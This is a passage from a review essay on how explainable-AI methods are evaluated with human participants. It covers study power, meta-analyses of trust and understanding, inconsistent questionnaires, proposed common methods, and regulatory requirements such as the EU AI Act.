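The size of the pooled effect makes it possible to work out how large a single study should be. Researchers usually want an 80 per cent chance of detecting a true effect, called 80 per cent power, at the 5 per cent significance threshold. For two equal groups and an effect of d:

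people per group = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d² ≈ 15.7 / d²

The 1.96 comes from the significance threshold and the 0.84 from the desired power. A study needs about 58 people per group to detect an effect of 0.52, the difference between explained advice and no help. It needs about 1,940 per group (15.7/0.0081) to detect an effect of 0.09, and about 6,300 per group to detect an effect of 0.05, the estimate from the low-risk studies.

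A study that splits 165 people into two groups has 80 per cent power only for effects of about 0.44 or more. If the true effect is 0.09, the study has about a 9 per cent chance of a significant result. A measured benefit would have to be at least 0.3 to be significant, so any significant benefit would overestimate the true effect by a factor of three or more. More than a quarter of such studies would find that people did slightly worse with explanations.

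Studies of this size would therefore produce conflicting results even if explanations had the same small effect everywhere. Schemmer and colleagues pooled even smaller comparisons with AI advice alone, averaging 91 people each. The heterogeneity in Haag's analysis suggests that the true effect also varies, but counting the studies that reached significance can't show how.

The same caution applies to differences within a study. *Improving understanding and trust in AI* (2026) tested two kinds of counterfactual explanation, one giving a single value that would change the decision and the other a range of values. People relied on the AI significantly more when given ranges than when given no explanation. Single values also increased reliance, but not significantly. These results do not establish that ranges work better than single values, because that would require comparing the two directly.

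Researchers can increase a study's statistical power without adding participants by having each person make more decisions, which reduces the effect of luck on their scores. They can also test each person with and without explanations, although practice may then affect the results.

### A correlation between explainability and trust

Atf and Lewis (2025), in *Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?*, pooled 90 studies and found a correlation of about 0.2 between trust and explainability, with heterogeneity (I²) of 78 per cent. They call the correlation moderate in their summary, but it accounts for only about 4 per cent of the variation in trust. A larger problem is that it is hard to tell what the studies measured as "trust" and "explainability".

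Atf and Lewis do not specify how the studies scored explainability. The score could reflect whether people received an explanation, in an experiment, or how understandable they thought the system was, in a survey. These measures can give very different results, as the experiment by Truss and colleagues shows. Adding a written explanation to a chart raised trust by 0.26 points on a five-point scale, but trust rose by about 0.68 points for each point that a person's perceived understanding rose. The first number is the effect of adding the explanation, while the second is a relationship between two ratings by the same person, and a good general impression could raise both.

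Trust is just as unclear. Thirty of the 90 studies measured it through interviews or observation, but observation may instead record reliance, which is whether people follow the system's advice. In the loan experiment by He and colleagues, explanations changed people's reliance far more than their stated trust, so the experiment could contribute a large effect or almost none, depending on which measure the meta-analyst chose.

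Averaging also hides cases where trust should fall. If one explanation rightly raises trust in a sound model by 0.4 standard deviations and another rightly lowers trust in a biased model by the same amount, their average effect is zero.

The pooled correlation therefore has no clear meaning. It is some evidence that people who rate a system as explainable, or who receive explanations, tend to report a little more trust. A bank can't use it to predict how introducing explanations would affect its officers' trust, let alone whether the change would be desirable.

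### Why nobody has pooled understanding

There appears to be no meta-analysis of how explanations affect people's understanding of AI systems, although understanding is the most obvious thing for an explanation to improve.

Results are hard to combine partly because studies measure understanding of different things. In healthcare alone, Donoso-Guzmán and colleagues list separate measures for understanding the system's outputs (6 sources cited), the explanation (18) and the model's behaviour (24). A single study may also measure understanding in several ways. A study by He and colleagues used four measures, including how well people felt they understood the features, how well they felt they understood the system, and how much they felt they had learned.

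Standardising the scores would not solve this. If an explanation raises officers' ratings of their own understanding by 0.5 standard deviations and lowers their scores on a simulation test by 0.1, the average effect is a gain of 0.2, which describes neither result. Vaccaro and colleagues similarly warn that putting performance measures on a common scale lets them average gains in speed, accuracy and creative quality but does not make those gains equivalent in practice.

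*Antecedents and outcome of situation awareness* (2026) combined 87 studies from a neighbouring field. Situation awareness is close to understanding, and is the idea behind Sanneman and Shah's levels of understanding. People with better situation awareness tended to perform better. The field's widely shared definition of situation awareness probably made the studies easier to combine.

It may be possible to pool studies of explanations that use the same kind of test. Haag excluded 15 reports because people in them predicted the model's output, and that is more than the nine articles in Schemmer and colleagues' analysis of decisions. Pooling those 15 reports would require separating tests in which people could see the explanation from tests in which they couldn't, because a visible explanation can give away the answer.

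## How much published studies have in common

Systematic reviews can cover more of the literature than meta-analyses because they count what researchers did instead of combining their results. The counts show how often researchers test explanations with people, what they measure and whether they use the same questionnaires.

### One paper in five or fewer than one in a hundred

Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, report that 128 of 18,254 papers (0.7 per cent) tested their explanations with people. Nauta and colleagues had earlier found that about one in five of 300 papers from leading AI conferences had done so.

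Much of the gap comes from the way Suh and colleagues searched. They collected every paper in the Scopus database whose title or abstract contained a term such as "explainable AI" or "XAI", apart from reviews, workshop papers and papers not in English. A second search narrowed these to 253 papers that also had "human", "user" or "end-user" just before a word such as "test", "trial", "experiment", "evaluation" or "interview". The researchers read these 253, set aside 16 as off topic and found that 128 of the other 237 had tested people. They did not read the remaining 18,001 papers, but calculated the figure of 0.7 per cent as if none of those had tested people.

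The second search would miss an abstract that reads "In a user study, 200 participants predicted the model's output", because neither "study" nor "participants" is on the list. It would also miss "we evaluated the explanations with 50 users", because the words come in the wrong order. Rong and colleagues included "user study", "participant" and "human subject" among their search terms.

A review of healthcare studies suggests that the search by Suh and colleagues missed many papers. Donoso-Guzmán and colleagues included 82 papers with user studies and excluded another 56 that had evaluated a system with people, because the AI was simulated, the participants had no relevant knowledge or the description lacked details. Those 138 papers in one field are more than Suh and colleagues found in all fields together, so the 0.7 per cent is a lower limit. Suh and colleagues accept that their search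 was imprecise, but they point out that even a tenfold error would raise the share only to 7 per cent.

The two figures also have different denominators. The 18,254 papers include any that mention explainable AI in the abstract, even if the researchers used explanations only to make a scientific discovery. Suh and colleagues agree that such work probably needs no user test, though they think such papers are a small minority. The share also differs in reviews of narrower fields. Suh and colleagues cite a review of explainable reinforcement learning in which 8 of 25 papers included user testing, and Mangold and colleagues cite one of explainable robots and software agents in which 59 per cent of 62 studies did.

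Some claims need no participants, as Doshi-Velez and Kim accept, so a low rate of user testing does not prove that researchers think such tests are unnecessary. The 109 papers that used the language of human testing in their titles or abstracts but tested nobody are harder to excuse. Some argued that their method was explainable by design. Others compared their method's output with labels people had supplied earlier, which does not show whether anyone understood it.

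Researchers who know that explanations often go untested on people seem about as likely as others to test their own. Eleven of the 253 papers cited a 2017 article in which Tim Miller and colleagues reported that none of 23 workshop papers had tested explanations on people. Six of the eleven ran such a test, roughly the same proportion as in the whole group.

The best estimate for leading AI conferences is still Nauta and colleagues' figure that one in five papers evaluates its explanations with users. Most papers that present explanations do not involve users, although most people who write about evaluation think they should.

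### Doctors in small groups, volunteers in large ones

Kim, Maathuis and Sent (2024), in *Human-centered evaluation of explainable AI applications*, reviewed 73 papers describing 77 user studies. They recorded whether the participants were people who would use the system in practice.

| Participants | Studies | Average number of people | Largest study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts who would use the system, such as doctors or teachers | 26 | 24 | 124 |
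| Lay people who would use it, such as online chess players | 18 | 141 | 500 |
| Lay people who would not use it | 33 | 165 | 1,343 |

The studies closest to real use are the smallest. A study that splits 24 doctors into two groups of 12 has 80 per cent power only for effects of about 1.1 standard deviations or more (the square root of 15.7/12). Haag's pooled estimate for the effect of explanations on decisions was 0.09. The larger studies can detect smaller effects, but many of them tested volunteers from crowdsourcing websites on tasks they would never do at work.

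Studies in the healthcare review had an average of 34.5 participants. Of the 41 that used only quantitative methods, 21 had 16 participants or fewer, and just six of those papers acknowledge that the sample was too small. Donoso-Guzmán and colleagues advise researchers who can recruit only a few clinicians to interview them thoroughly instead of calculating averages. That seems right, since a dozen doctors can explain in detail why a heatmap confuses them but are too few to provide a precise estimate of its effect on diagnoses.

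Some papers leave out details needed for even this kind of assessment. Of the 128 papers that Suh and colleagues counted as including a human evaluation, 13 did not report how many people took part. Many papers also did not describe participants' expertise or their relationship to the researchers, which matters because a colleague who helped build a system may be inclined to praise it. Some evaluations only asked people whether they thought the method was explainable, yes or no, and others compared the method's explanation with one that contained obvious mistakes.

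Researchers also tend to test professionals more than the people the decisions affect. In healthcare, 75 of the 82 papers included people with medical training, but only three examined how people with the relevant condition used the explanations. A bank that studied only its loan officers would similarly not learn whether Maria could understand why it refused her a loan.

### Four constructs that keep returning

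Kim and colleagues found 30 components of a good explanation in their 77 studies. Eleven concern the explanation itself, such as whether users find it sufficient or can act on it. Another 17 concern people's experience of the AI system, such as their trust in it. The other two, task performance and the discovery of new insights, concern results.

Most of the 30 are rare, but four constructs appear regularly in all the reviews that counted them.

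| | Kim and colleagues | Rong and colleagues | Mangold and colleagues | Donoso-Guzmán and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What they counted | 77 studies | 97 papers | 65 studies | 82 healthcare papers |
| Trust | 46 (60%) | 31 (32%) | 31 (48%) | 29 to 31 (35–38%) |
| Understanding | 31 (40%) | 38 (39%) | 19 to 27 (29–42%) | 33 (40%) |
| Satisfaction | 22 (29%) | 10 (10%) | 15 (23%) | 11 (13%) |
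| Task performance | 20 (26%) | 20 (21%) | 13 (20%) | 23 (28%) |

(The healthcare review contains three slightly different counts of trust. Mangold and colleagues list 19 studies of how easy people found the system to understand and 8 of their mental models, and some studies may have covered both.)

The search terms probably explain part of why trust looks like the dominant concern in two columns. Kim and colleagues required each abstract to contain "meaningful", "understandable", "interpretable" or a word beginning with "trust", which they acknowledge favoured studies of trust and understanding. Mangold and colleagues searched for papers containing "trust", "cognitive load" or "engagement". In the two reviews that did not search for trust, about a third of the papers measured it, and more measured understanding.

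Kim and colleagues' selection criteria also affected the counts. They left out systems that work with images, which excluded nearly all the heatmap studies, whereas images were the second most common kind of data in healthcare. They also left out robots and chatbots that explain their own actions, and required studies to compare at least two conditions, such as an explanation and no explanation. Despite these differences, the shares for understanding and task performance are reassuringly similar. But the reviews are not fully independent. For example, Kim and colleagues and Mangold and colleagues both included a study by Hernandez-Bocanegra and Ziegler of explanations given in conversation.

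Studies often measure different constructs, even though they draw on a shared list of four. Two studies picked at random from Kim and colleagues' 77 have a 35 per cent chance of both measuring trust. The chance is 16 per cent for understanding, 8 per cent for satisfaction and 6 per cent for task performance. Anyone comparing two explanations across studies will often find that one researcher measured trust and the other measured accuracy.

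Besides these four, studies measure many other constructs that few researchers use. Mangold and colleagues kept only concepts that appeared in at least five studies and listed more than 60 others in an appendix, including fairness, friendliness, fun and willingness to pay. They also excluded "explainability", because only three of the 65 studies measured something under that name. The philosopher Timo Speith counted nearly 250 proposed properties in a larger set of 160 publications.

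### Different names and real disagreements

These totals exaggerate how much researchers disagree, because many of the names overlap in meaning. Kim and colleagues deliberately kept the distinctions they found in the papers, and six of their 30 components are ways of measuring trust. They also match "context", one of Nauta and colleagues' twelve properties, to nine of their components. A reviewer can therefore produce a longer list just by dividing the same ideas more finely.

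The clearest case of one measure with several names is how often people follow an AI's advice. Kim and colleagues count agreement with the AI as a measure of trust, and Rong and colleagues call it "observed trust". Donoso-Guzmán and colleagues use "explanation power" for whether an explanation gets people to accept a prediction, and "reliance" only for people's willingness to hand control to the machine. Under that definition, they found only two healthcare papers on reliance. They also describe six studies that recorded how far people changed their answers, and four that recorded agreement with the system or changes in how people saw its output. If reliance means following advice, most of these ten studies measured it.

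Satisfaction has the opposite problem, since one name covers several constructs. Hoffman and colleagues define it as a feeling of understanding, Donoso-Guzmán and colleagues' healthcare review defines it as fulfilment while using the system, and Rong and colleagues group it with mental workload and ease of use. Because only 11 papers measured satisfaction, Donoso-Guzmán and colleagues conclude that it matters less in healthcare than general frameworks suggest. That conclusion depends partly on their definition, because many of the ratings they counted as understanding would count as satisfaction under Hoffman and colleagues' definition.

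Even with a common vocabulary, researchers would still disagree, at least in practice, about whether asking people if they understand is enough. Of the 38 papers on understanding that Rong and colleagues found, 25 tested people's knowledge, and nine of those also asked for ratings. Of the 33 in the healthcare review, 17 relied entirely on people's own reports, and only two used a questionnaire to find out what mental model people had formed. Both reviews report that about 40 per cent of papers measured understanding, but those papers typically used a test in Rong and colleagues' review and a rating in the healthcare review.

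Researchers also disagree about whether an evaluation must assess the explanation itself. Only 26 of Mangold and colleagues' 65 studies asked people whether the explanation was useful or satisfying. The others measured outcomes such as trust in the whole system or success at the task. Mangold and colleagues argue that every study should assess the explanations, because otherwise a system could do well with explanations that contribute nothing. But a study that compares people with and without explanations can already detect this. If the two groups perform equally well, the explanations are not helping, whatever people think of them. Ratings are more useful when every participant sees the same system, since no such comparison is possible.

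Reviewers also differ on what counts as a test of explainable AI. Kim and colleagues accepted studies in which a person or a script simulated the AI, since these can still show what users prefer. Donoso-Guzmán and colleagues rejected 19 such papers because a real model limits what an explanation can contain. They rejected another 18 because the participants lacked relevant knowledge, such as lay people judging a breast cancer prediction. Kim and colleagues included 33 studies with participants who would never use the system. Both policies are defensible, but they lead reviewers to summarize different sets of studies.

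### Questionnaires that change with every study

Researchers who agree on what to measure still tend to write their own questions. Of the 73 papers in Kim and colleagues' review, only 19 shared an evaluation framework with another reviewed paper. The other 54 wrote new measures or adapted them from a study that no other reviewed paper drew on.

Few of the questionnaires have had the kind of validation that Schuff and colleagues carried out. Mangold and colleagues checked this separately for each construct.

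| Construct | Questionnaires | Validated, at least in part |
|---|---|---|
| Trust | 28 | 4 |
| Understandability | 18 | 5 |
| Usefulness of the system | 16 | 5 |
| Usefulness of the explanation | 17 | 1 |
| Satisfaction with the explanation | 15 | 1 |
| Transparency | 7 | 0 |

That is 16 out of 101. The two constructs about the explanation itself have only two validated questionnaires between them, although a published scale for satisfaction has existed since 2018. In healthcare, 20 papers measured mental effort, but only five used the NASA-TLX, which has been available for decades.

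Even researchers who choose a published scale often alter it. Kim and colleagues found four studies that used Hoffman and colleagues' Explanation Satisfaction Scale and concluded that none had used the original form. Two used eight statements and a five-point scale, one used five statements and a seven-point scale, and the fourth gave no details.

This verdict may be too harsh on the first two of the four studies. Kim and colleagues describe the original as nine statements whose importance people rate on a three-point scale, which sounds like the experts' check of the draft statements. The finished questionnaire has eight statements and a five-point scale, as in those two studies, so they may have kept at least its length and answer format. The reviewers and the researchers they reviewed seem to have taken different versions for the original, which shows how hard it is to use a standard scale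 consistently.

Changes to a well-known trust questionnaire are easier to establish. Harrison McKnight and colleagues published it in 2002 to measure trust in online shops. One part covers beliefs about a shop's competence (four statements), benevolence (three) and integrity (four). Among the studies that Kim and colleagues describe, one kept all eleven statements and the seven-point scale. Another used one statement about benevolence and one about competence, with a five-point scale. A third used five statements about benevolence and competence, and took some of its wording from a later version by other researchers. In that version, the statement that the system "would do its best to help me" became one about wanting to understand the user's needs and preferences.

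Leaving statements out of a questionnaire does more harm to comparisons between studies than changing the number of points on the scale, because a meta-analyst can standardise scores from different scales. If the statements correlate with each other at 0.5 on average, eleven of them have a Cronbach's alpha of 0.92, but two have an alpha of only 0.67. Less reliable scores contain more random variation, which makes standardised effects look smaller. An explanation that truly raised trust by 0.5 standard deviations would appear to raise it by about 0.48 with all eleven statements and 0.41 with two. Choosing only statements about competence could distort the comparison further, because people may come to see a system as more competent but no more benevolent.

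Some alterations are reasonable. A loan officer buys nothing from the bank's model, so McKnight and colleagues' statements about willingness to buy would not apply. Long questionnaires also tire people, and a busy doctor is unlikely to answer twenty questions. But researchers who shorten a scale for good reasons still have to report which statements remain, and several of these studies did not. Donoso-Guzmán and colleagues also noticed that some authors used a standard questionnaire but reported the answers question by question, without the overall score needed for comparison.

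These reviews all cover papers published before mid-2024. Two papers from 2025 show that similar habits have continued, though two examples are too few to tell how common they are. In *Uncertainty Awareness and Trust in Explainable AI*, Newen, Bodemer and colleagues (2025) compared two ways of informing people about models that read handwritten digits. Ninety-six people saw only accuracy figures, and another 100 also saw pictures of where the models were uncertain.

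The researchers used Hoffman and colleagues' scale to measure satisfaction, inserting "the machine learner" as the name of the system, the kind of change any user of the scale has to make. Participants had to be fluent in German, so they probably read a translation. To measure trust, the researchers used only "some aspects" of a published scale and added their own rating items for qualities such as reliability and competence. Those ratings ran from 1 for complete agreement to 6 for complete disagreement, so a low number meant high trust, the reverse of most studies.

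In *Preliminary Quantitative Study on Explainability and Trust in AI Systems*, Sunny (2025) had 15 people play a game in which they approved or refused loans with an AI's advice. The game had four versions, ranging from no explanation to one that people could question, so on average fewer than four people used each. Sunny adapted the trust statements partly from Hoffman and colleagues. The appendix gives a 1-to-7 scale for the answers, but the printed questionnaire has five options.

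To measure explainability, Sunny derived statements from Nauta and colleagues' twelve properties and had participants rate them from 1 to 5. Those properties are a list of things to evaluate, not a questionnaire, and people cannot observe all of them. For example, Sunny included correctness, but participants who see only the explanation can rate only whether it seems correct. Participants who received no explanation also rated explainability, giving it an average of 2.81 out of 5.

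## Proposals for a common method and the case against one

Results are hard to compare when researchers write new questions for every study. Several groups have proposed remedies, ranging from ready-made experiments to a form for documenting whatever a researcher chose to measure.

### Experiments that others can reuse

In spring 2025, twenty researchers met at Dagstuhl, a German centre for computer science seminars, to design experiments that others could reuse. Stumpf and colleagues recommend measuring understanding both by asking people how well they understand a system and by testing them. They want to compare the two results because people may use a system too much if they overestimate their understanding and too little if they underestimate it.

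The seminar also suggests recording people's confidence in each answer as a percentage, which, unlike a rating out of 5, can be compared directly with their test score. If a loan officer predicts ten of the model's decisions with an average confidence of 85 per cent and gets six right, he is overconfident by 25 points. The seminar advises researchers to report results for each question as well. An officer who scores 70 per cent overall may have got every simple prediction right and failed whenever he had to say what would change the decision.

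Stumpf and colleagues treat reliance as behaviour that researchers can observe, but see no distinct way to measure trust. When the AI's advice is a number, they suggest measuring how far people move towards it:

weight on advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (AI's estimate − first estimate)

If an officer first puts Maria's risk at 14 per cent, sees the model's estimate of 24 per cent and settles on 19 per cent, the weight is 5/10, or 0.5. This does not show whether he was right to change his estimate.

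The seminar did not consistently separate trust from reliance. Its report lists bets on the AI's answers as a measure of self-reported trust, but lists investment games, in which people bet points on the AI, as a measure of reliance. The seminar's plan for the intensive-care study counts a nurse as over-reliant whenever her final choice matches a wrong recommendation, even if she had picked the same patient before seeing it. Schemmer and colleagues exclude such cases, so the two methods would still give different over-reliance rates for the same decisions.

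The seminar advises checking an explanation's faithfulness before testing it with people, since there is little point in measuring how well people understand a false account of the model. Stumpf and colleagues describe a check much like a deletion test but do not choose a score or a pass mark. The choice of score matters because two common scores can rank the same explanations in opposite orders, as in the example of Tom's refusal.

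At least one participant defines explanation in a way that fits this rule poorly. Peter Clark of the Allen Institute for AI described explanations as arguments for why a conclusion is valid, which need not reflect how the model reached it. He would check whether the facts are correct, the reasoning is sound, users can follow it, and it helps them predict other answers. A letter arguing soundly that Maria cannot afford the repayments could pass the first three checks even if affordability played no part in the model's decision.

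One of the seminar's case studies concerns software that decides which job applicants get an interview. The aim is to find out which explanations help applicants, hiring managers, job-centre staff and watchdogs such as unions judge whether the software is fair. Each participant would see one of six screen designs and answer a questionnaire about how well the software does its job. Online volunteers could play the applicants, but the group doubted that they could convincingly play hiring managers.

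The planned measures include perceived fairness, satisfaction, trust and actual understanding. However, the plan does not specify whether the software is fair, so nobody could tell whether a high fairness rating was a success. Researchers could solve this by giving half the participants a version with a known bias and comparing how many in each half call it unfair.

For the study in which experts correct a tumour classifier, the seminar recommends including three mistakes in 20 images, because people who see many more may stop trusting the system. But each expert then has only three chances to catch a mistake, and a study with 12 doctors would have 36 such chances in total.

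### A form for documenting any measure

In *Evaluation Cards for XAI Metrics*, Gipiškis and Kurasova (2026) leave the choice of measure to researchers and ask them to document it in a standard way. They reviewed eleven surveys of evaluation methods from 2021 to 2025 and found five recurring problems. Researchers introduce measures without saying which property each is meant to capture, and report scores without stating the conditions under which they are valid. They seldom test how sensitive or stable a new measure is, rarely discuss why its results differ from those of other measures, and often supply no software for it. One of the surveys counted nearly a hundred measures and found papers using the same name for different calculations.

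The proposed card has twelve fields, which researchers would fill in as an appendix when they introduce a measure. The idea comes from model cards and datasheets, which are short standard descriptions of AI models and data sets. The card does not require a particular measure or type of test, and researchers may mark a field as not applicable if they give a reason.

Gipiškis and Kurasova filled in a sample card for the deletion score. Under "gaming risk", which means ways to score well without a better explanation, they note that a method could pick parts of a picture whose removal makes it look unnatural, so the model's confidence would fall for the wrong reason. They say this would produce a high score, but in the original version of the measure a low score is better. The card has no field for which direction is better.

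Gipiškis and Kurasova call the card a minimum standard. They acknowledge that it does not settle which properties explanations should have, or whether "faithfulness" in one paper means the same as "fidelity" in another. It also applies only to studies that introduce a measure, but much of the inconsistency in questionnaires arises later, when other researchers shorten or reword a published scale.

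### A card for the bank's simulation test

The card can also describe a test with people. In this example, trainees at Maria's bank study past decisions, half of them with explanations and half without. They then predict the model's decisions on 20 new applications without seeing any explanations.

| Field | Entry for the simulation test |
|---|---|
| Target construct | Actual understanding of the model, but only the ability to predict its decisions |
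| Level of evaluation | Human-grounded, even with real loan officers, because predicting the model is not their job |
| Context | A model that approves or refuses loans; explanations of single decisions; ten approvals and ten refusals in the test |
| Assumptions | Trainees answer from what they have learned about the model, and the 20 applications are typical of those it will receive |
| Validation evidence | Mixed: in Baer and colleagues' experiment, only 12 of the 23 best predictors given perfect highlights could name the pattern the AI used |
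| Ways to score high without explaining | Letting trainees see text that gives away the decision; using test cases that mostly have the same answer; using cases that anyone who knows lending would get right |
| Known failures | Trainees may follow a cue that only happens to match the model's; good predictors may still accept its mistakes |
| Relationship to other measures | Weakly related to how well people feel they understand |
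| If measures disagree | Prefer this test for an outside auditor, and the share of right decisions for a loan officer |
| Limitations | Unsuitable for a model too complex for anyone to predict |

The "context" entry would help a reader compare two banks that both report 75 per cent correct predictions. If 80 per cent of one bank's test cases were approvals, its trainees did worse than someone who always answered "approve".

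For this test, the card needs additional fields for the number of participants, their experience, the comparison group, and whether people could see the explanation while they answered. Gipiškis and Kurasova seem to have had computed measures in mind, and most of these details don't apply to those.

### What official documents require

Government agencies and standards bodies could impose a common method, but the main documents so far mostly define goals. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published its principles in September 2021. Phillips, Hahn and colleagues (2021), in *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, propose that an explainable system should:

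1. give evidence or reasons for its outputs or processes;
2. give explanations that the intended audience understands;
3. give explanations that correctly reflect how it produced the output;
4. operate only under the conditions it was designed for, and only when it is confident enough in its answer.

The second principle concerns whether people understand the explanation, so researchers can hardly check it without people. Phillips and colleagues describe simulation tests, decision tasks and rating scales that researchers have used, but they don't choose among them, and they call measuring this principle ongoing work. The tests also don't quite match the principle, because a simulation test shows whether people can predict the model, which is different from understanding the explanation. Phillips and colleagues found too little research on evaluating the fourth principle to discuss.

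They also looked at how well people meet the same principles when explaining their own judgments. One review they cite found that most types of explanation forensic scientists give to juries are misleading or confusing. Explanations written by experts may therefore be a less demanding baseline than Doshi-Velez and Kim wanted.

The international standards bodies ISO and IEC published a technical specification on explainability, TS 6254, in September 2025. ISO/IEC (2025) define explainability as a property that enables "a given human audience to comprehend the reasons for the system's behaviour". The document describes methods and offers guidance to groups from developers to regulators. About two of its more than 60 pages cover how to evaluate explainability.

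In a March draft, ISO/IEC (2025) also defined "behavioural accuracy" as how well the outcomes that an explanation leads to match the system's actual decisions, which is close to what a simulation test measures. The draft defines an explanation more loosely. An explanation may express a "rationale", which identifies what affected the decision, or a "justification", which is enough to support the decision whether or not it played any part in it. Clark's arguments would count as explanations under this definition, although they could fail the seminar's faithfulness check.

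Article 13 of the European Union's AI Act, which is binding, requires high-risk systems to be transparent enough for the organisations that use them to "interpret a system's output and use it appropriately", as quoted in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 13*. Article 86 entitles people affected by a decision to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI's role and the main elements of the decision, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 86 Right to Explanation of Individual Decision-Making*, a law firm's copy of the text. The Act counts assessing people's creditworthiness as high-risk, so if Maria's bank were in the EU, Article 13 would cover its officers and Article 86 would cover Maria.

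Neither article prescribes a test with people. A provider could argue that its instructions make the system's output easy to interpret without showing that any loan officer has been able to interpret it.

Most of these duties do not apply yet. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 according to FPF's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026), postponed the rules for high-risk systems. Article 13 will apply from 2 December 2027 to uses such as lending, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products. The timing of Article 86 is less clear. *Digital Omnibus AI*, a summary by the German law firm SRD Rechtsanwälte, does not list Article 86 among the postponed sections. But Article 86 covers only high-risk systems, and the rules for classifying systems as high-risk were postponed.

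### The argument over a single method

Kim and colleagues argue for common instruments in *Human-centered evaluation of explainable AI applications*. They imagine two studies that add the same kind of SHAP explanation to similar systems. One finds that people trust the system more, and the other finds no change in trust. The results may differ because of the participants, the task or the workplace, but also because of the questionnaires. If both studies had used the same definition of trust and the same procedure, researchers could rule out the questionnaires and look for another cause. Kim and colleagues therefore want precise definitions first, then agreed measures for each construct, and finally complete procedures such as a standard questionnaire about understanding.

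The argument against a common method is that users and purposes differ too much. Q. Vera Liao and colleagues, including Doshi-Velez, argued in 2022 for "contextualized evaluation", in which the relevant criteria depend on how people will use the explanation. Stumpf and colleagues built on that work, adding that an explanation can rarely do well on every criterion, so evaluators have to set priorities for each use. Phillips and colleagues also want measurements that adapt to different audiences.

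Kim and colleagues themselves provide some evidence for this side. They interviewed people at two financial organisations where staff use an AI's risk score and a list of the most important features. Staff who approved credit could work with the list because they mostly checked factors one by one. Those who investigated fraud found it insufficient because they needed to combine the factors into a plausible story of how someone had committed the fraud.

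These interviews show that the two groups need different explanations, but not that they need different measures. A researcher could score both groups by how many cases they decide correctly. That score might show that a list of features helps one group more than the other, which is the kind of discovery Kim and colleagues hope for.

Haufe and colleagues argue that both sides start in the wrong place, because researchers design a method first and look for uses afterwards, without ever defining what a correct explanation would be. In their example, a disease is linked to blood pressure but not to age. Age nevertheless scores as important on a deletion test, and a doctor may wrongly conclude that older people are more at risk.

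Haufe and colleagues propose a formal requirement to prevent such mistakes. Under this requirement, the statistical association property, a method may mark a feature as important only if the feature is statistically related to the outcome in the data. They report that SHAP, LIME and counterfactual explanations all violate it.

The same problem affects audits. If a hiring model gives weight to an applicant's sex, it may be discriminating, or it may be correcting for the effect of sex on another feature, such as a biased test score. An auditor can't distinguish between these cases using an explanation that only lists sex as important.

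Haufe and colleagues want developers to find out what users need to know, turn this into a formal problem, and only then design a method. They would check the method mathematically and on artificial data for which the right explanation is known. They consider human judgment important but insufficient, since an expert may reject a correct explanation when the model has found a pattern nobody knew about.

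Haufe and colleagues expect several formal definitions of correctness, so formal definitions would not produce a single measure either. For example, a developer who wants to keep only the features the disease model uses needs a list that includes age, while a doctor who wants to know which features are associated with the disease needs a list that omits it. Haufe and colleagues also accept that nobody can prove mathematically that a formal definition matches what users meant. They would instead seek consensus among people from different fields, so their method depends on some of the agreement that the field lacks.

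### One agreed measure for each purpose

A compromise would be to agree on one measure for each purpose. This works fairly well for decision support, where most studies could report the share of correct decisions. Researchers would also have to agree on a comparison group, because explanations look far more useful when the people who receive them are compared with people who have no help than with people who have only the AI's advice. For audits, researchers could agree to plant a known fault in a model and count how many auditors find it.

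Agreeing on a measure is harder for advice to refused applicants, because the applicant and the bank want different results. Suppose Maria closes an old credit card because an explanation recommended it, and the model then approves her. She is no more likely to repay the loan than before. Haufe and colleagues point out more generally that changing a model's output need not change the outcome it predicts. Maria would judge the advice by whether she gets the loan, while the bank would judge it by whether she repays. Researchers would have to split this purpose in two before they could agree on a measure for each part.

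A shared procedure for measuring understanding is more realistic than a shared test, because questions about a loan model are useless for a system that ranks patients. Stumpf and colleagues point to a validated procedure, the situation awareness global assessment technique. Researchers analyse a job to find out what a person needs to know, then pause a simulation of it at intervals and ask about those facts. The questions change with the job, but the way of choosing and asking them stays the same. Scores from two jobs still wouldn't be directly comparable, because one set of questions may be harder, but researchers could compare how much explanations improve the scores in each job.

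### Signs of adoption

Kim and colleagues' count is still the best evidence of how readily researchers share methods. Only about a quarter of the papers shared a framework with another, though the search ended in November 2023, before the seminar and the card. One small sign of reuse since then is that Waterschoot and Tintarev's restaurant experiment used the statement "I can predict how the model will behave", which comes from earlier studies and is among those the seminar recommends for perceived understanding. But Tintarev told the seminar that few researchers in explainable AI repeat earlier studies.

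To get their card adopted, Gipiškis and Kurasova would start with specialised workshops, add the card to the reproducibility checklists that major conferences already use, and have language models draft the factual fields. They point out that model cards and datasheets are now widely used. This suggests that researchers may adopt a form that records their choices, but it is little evidence of whether they would accept an instrument that restricts those choices.

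European standards may have more force, because a company that follows an official "harmonised" standard is presumed to comply with the matching parts of the AI Act. A standard that required tests with users would give companies a strong reason to run them. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), an online briefing updated on 21 October 2026, reports that the European Commission requested standards for high-risk systems in May 2023 and the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They published the first standard, which covers how providers manage quality, in October 2026 and are still developing the others.
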